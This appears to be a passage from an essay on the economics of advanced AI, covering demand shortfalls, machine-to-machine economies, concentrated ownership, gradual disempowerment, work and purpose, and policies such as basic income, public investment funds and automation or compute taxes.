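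An economy can still fail to spend all its income. If the owners of capital earn 180 but want to consume only 100 and invest 50, the remaining 30 goes unspent, and firms that can't sell everything will cut production. Normally interest rates would fall until somebody borrowed the 30, but a central bank can't push them far below zero. The government can borrow and spend the money instead. Fornaro and Wolf, in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, argue that workers will share in the gains from AI only with the right macroeconomic policies. Japan had interest rates close to zero for most of the 25 years to 2024, and its economy grew slowly but didn't collapse.

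Owners also buy different products from workers. In the example, workers' income falls by two thirds while total income doubles. A discount supermarket could go bankrupt while builders of data centres and large yachts had more orders than they could fill. The supermarket's owner may reasonably call this a collapse in demand, but a worker who can no longer afford to shop there has a much worse problem.

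The people who lost their jobs could also trade with each other. Even if no one in the automated economy buys their work, a laid-off baker can still sell bread to a laid-off plumber. Restrepo's proof that total wages don't fall relies on this possibility. Something like it happened in the Austrian town of Wörgl in 1932, when about a third of the area's workers had no job. People there had skills, tools and materials, and were short mainly of money. The mayor issued local money to pay people for public works, and shops accepted it. The town got new roads and a bridge before the central bank stopped the experiment in 1933.

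Displaced workers couldn't grow food for each other without land or energy. American cropland rented for an average of about 160 dollars an acre in 2024, according to the US Department of Agriculture, and solar developers commonly offer several times that. Solar farms use so little land that they have hardly affected food prices. But if the economy needed a thousand times as much electricity, developers could outbid farmers almost everywhere, and people without money would have nowhere to grow food. Kotlikoff compares workers to horses. By his figures, the United States had about 25 million horses a century ago and has fewer than 7 million now. Horses couldn't have kept a field for themselves because they own nothing. Whether displaced people could keep one would depend largely on who owned the land.

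Small groups also can't make complicated things. A million people could probably build houses and teach their children, but they couldn't make modern cancer drugs or computer chips without buying from outside. If machine-made medicine became cheap enough, they might manage with very little outside income, though they would still need some. After a generation, they would also have lost many of the skills people had before the machines.

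### An economy without human buyers

Most of these arguments assume that the buyers are people. In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether they have to be. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother drives her child to football practice in one of the cars. The company gradually replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines because each replacement is profitable. An automated fund then buys the company, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If the same thing happened everywhere, production could keep growing without serving anybody.

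In the essay's simplest case, one company makes mining robots from steel, and another uses the robots to mine ore and make more steel. Suppose a robot mines enough ore for three tonnes of steel before it wears out, and building a new robot takes two tonnes. Each generation can then produce one with 1.5 times as many robots, so one robot becomes more than 3,300 after twenty generations, and statisticians would record this growth as an investment boom.

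Economists have long known that an economy could, in theory, be driven by investment rather than consumer spending. In a model that John von Neumann published in 1937, the economy grows fastest when firms reinvest all their profits, and workers' food is an input to production, like coal. Real economies can also invest a large share of their output. In China, investment has taken around 40 per cent of output for two decades, about as much as households consume.

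Alexander doubts that anyone would deliberately set up a loop with no people in it. The first companies exist to sell to people, the next ones to supply those companies, and so on, so the whole structure should serve human wants. People also put up the first money, so they should ultimately own everything. He takes the danger of gradual drift more seriously. If there are a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the final customer, and each serves the next only 99 per cent faithfully, the mine serves the customer 37 per cent faithfully. He points to proposals for floating platforms midway between New York and London, which would let traders profit from tiny delays in financial data. He isn't sure whose needs they would meet.

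People might also give machines money and goals. A rich philanthropist could set up an automated foundation that buys mathematical research for ever. Alexander thinks such buyers would matter only in proportion to the money they held. That is reassuring if their share of wealth stays constant, but a fund that reinvests everything will grow faster than people who spend part of their income. If all wealth earned 5 per cent a year and everyone else spent 3 of those 5 percentage points, a fund that started with 0.1 per cent of the world's wealth would own more than everyone else combined after about 240 years.

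One of his readers objected that even if nearly everyone became economically useless, a few million extremely rich people would still be customers. So an economy can probably do without most human buyers, and might even do without all of them. In that case, its spending would be almost no guide to what superintelligence was worth to people. Investment benefits an owner only if she eventually sells or consumes something, and that never happens if machines just keep buying from each other.

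### Ownership and political power

If wages stopped mattering, people's incomes would depend on what they owned. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine tenths of all household-owned shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve, while the poorer half hold about 1 per cent. That half now gets roughly 13 per cent of national income before tax, according to the World Inequality Database. If all income went to shareholders in today's proportions and output rose tenfold, as in Russell's estimate, the poorer half would get the equivalent of about 10 per cent of today's income, which is less than they get now. This ignores pensions, houses and government benefits, which would help many of them. The figures still suggest that how ownership is spread could matter more to most people than whether output rises fivefold or tenfold.

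Governments could tax the owners and share out the money, but *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that they might stop wanting to. It compares AI to oil. A government that lives off oil revenue doesn't need healthy, educated taxpayers, and many such governments have neglected their populations. Income and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of American federal revenue, much of it from wages. If that revenue came from a few AI companies instead, politicians would have less reason to keep citizens content and more reason to please the companies.

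*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire, and writers need readers. As machines replaced people in these roles, institutions could gradually stop serving people, even if no machine rebelled and nobody planned a coup. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for people to keep it in others, for example if automated companies used their wealth to influence the law.

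The comparison with oil is weaker than it first looks. Norway was a democracy with competent officials before it found oil, and it has remained one. In a 2011 paper, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that oil and minerals didn't generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after governments took control of the oil industry in the 1970s. If they are right, the harm depends on who collects the revenue, which a country could decide before the money arrives.

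Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet rich countries' governments spend about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions and rarely dare to cut them. Voting seems to protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and they rely on courts and police staffed by people. Nobody knows how well votes would protect a whole population whose government could replace its soldiers and officials with machines. Critics of the disempowerment argument also expect people to have their own capable AI, which could warn them when an institution was working against them. This would help only if the AI served its users rather than the company that sold it.

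### Work and purpose

A generous income wouldn't replace everything a job provides. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. The unemployed had far more free time but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half, although the library had stopped charging for them. Men who had once run clubs and argued about politics stood about in the street and could hardly say what they had done all day.

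But the villagers were also poor, and losing a job when others have one is humiliating. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb separated some of these effects in a 2014 study of German survey data. They found that long-term unemployed people became noticeably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. They still had no job and their incomes barely changed, but nobody expected them to work any more. This suggests that a good part of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet a social expectation, which could fade if hardly anyone had a job. However, a twenty-year-old who will never be needed would not have the decades of work that retired people can look back on, and there is very little evidence about how a whole generation of such people would fare.

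### Putting money back in buyers' hands

Cash payments are the most direct remedy. Giving every American adult 1,000 dollars a month would cost a little over 3 trillion dollars a year, or about a tenth of national output. If machines doubled output, the same payment would be about a twentieth of it. In a large American trial that Altman helped to fund, people with low incomes who received this amount for three years worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. The usual worry is that people would stop working, but this reduction is modest today and would hardly matter in an economy that no longer needed their labour.

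When the problem is a shortage of saving, payments to the young can raise output as well as support consumption. In the example with durable code, output eventually fell to 80. If the government took 20 from each generation in old age and gave it to the young, the young could save more, and output would settle at about 141 instead. Every generation from the first coders onwards would consume more than people did before the improvement, both in youth and in old age. Sachs and colleagues likewise find that redistribution between generations can make every generation better off. However, Kotlikoff expects the old to move their capital abroad if they fear that the government will take it.

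Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas object that a basic income wouldn't change any firm's decision to automate, which is correct in their model. A tax on profits fails for the same reason, because a firm that keeps 70 per cent of its profits still wants them to be as large as possible. But whether a policy changes firms' decisions to automate is a narrow test, because a family that gets 1,000 dollars can buy food with it whether or not its former employer automated too much.

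The main weakness of cash payments is political. Parliament has to approve them every year, and they might shrink if recipients have little bargaining power.

Shared ownership gives people a firmer claim on the output. *Ascended Economy?* suggests that governments or charities could give each citizen a few shares in the automated economy. Norway already does something similar with its oil money. Its public investment fund holds about 2 trillion dollars, or roughly 350,000 for each Norwegian, and the government aims to spend no more than about 3 per cent of it a year. Alaska's smaller fund pays residents directly, and each received 1,702 dollars in 2024. A national fund that held a fixed share of every large AI company would automatically pay more as the companies earned more, so payments would rise if income shifted from wages to AI profits.

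Shares that people can sell may not stay with them. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them for very little because they needed money or didn't understand what they had. A public fund avoids this, although a government that controls the fund can raid it. Giving workers shares in their own employer would help less, since people whose firms closed, or who never had a job, would get nothing. It would also barely slow automation. In the seven-firm example, giving workers all the profit would reduce the proportion of jobs that firms automate from 65 to 61 per cent.

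Only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe. In the example, each firm ignores 30 of the 35 in lost sales, so a tax of 30 for each automated job would bring automation down to 35 per cent. The government could use the revenue to support or retrain the people who lost their jobs. But the government would have to know which jobs a machine had replaced, and a new company that never hired anyone would have no replaced jobs to report.

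Computing is easier to measure, since it happens in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. A tax on it could raise buyers' incomes by bringing in revenue and by raising wages wherever the cost of a machine limits what an employer will pay. If the computing needed to replace a worker cost 20 dollars an hour, a 50 per cent tax would raise that limit to 30 dollars. But the tax would apply equally to computing that replaced no workers, such as a search for new antibiotics, and data centres could move to countries without the tax. Taxing the owners' income would harm research less, if the tax authorities could find it. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles concluded in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that a tax on robots makes sense while workers who trained for the old jobs are still employed, and should fall to zero as they retire.

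Acemoglu would rather change what developers build. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), he and Restrepo warned that too much investment was going into systems that replace workers while adding little to output, and too little into tools that make workers more productive or create new tasks for them. Fornaro and Wolf cite a 2026 paper by Acemoglu and colleagues for the concern that a wave of AI-driven automation could bring unemployment and greater inequality.

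His argument is strongest for machines that are only slightly cheaper than people. Suppose a law firm pays a trainee 100 and a machine can do her work for 98. Replacing her saves the firm 2, but trainees learn to be lawyers by doing this work, so the profession will have fewer experienced lawyers in fifteen years. The firm may not care, because a trainee it paid to teach might have left for a rival anyway.

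Tools that assist workers restore purchasing power through wages, so people keep their bargaining power and don't depend on parliament to vote for transfers. It is hard to tell in advance which tools these will be, since the same program can help an experienced accountant and replace her junior. The approach also has a time limit, because once a machine can do the whole job better and more cheaply, a developer can keep a person involved only by making the machine less useful, and buyers would have to pay for that. Steering development toward such tools could therefore support people's incomes substantially in the years before superintelligence, but afterwards most of their income would have to come from ownership and transfers.
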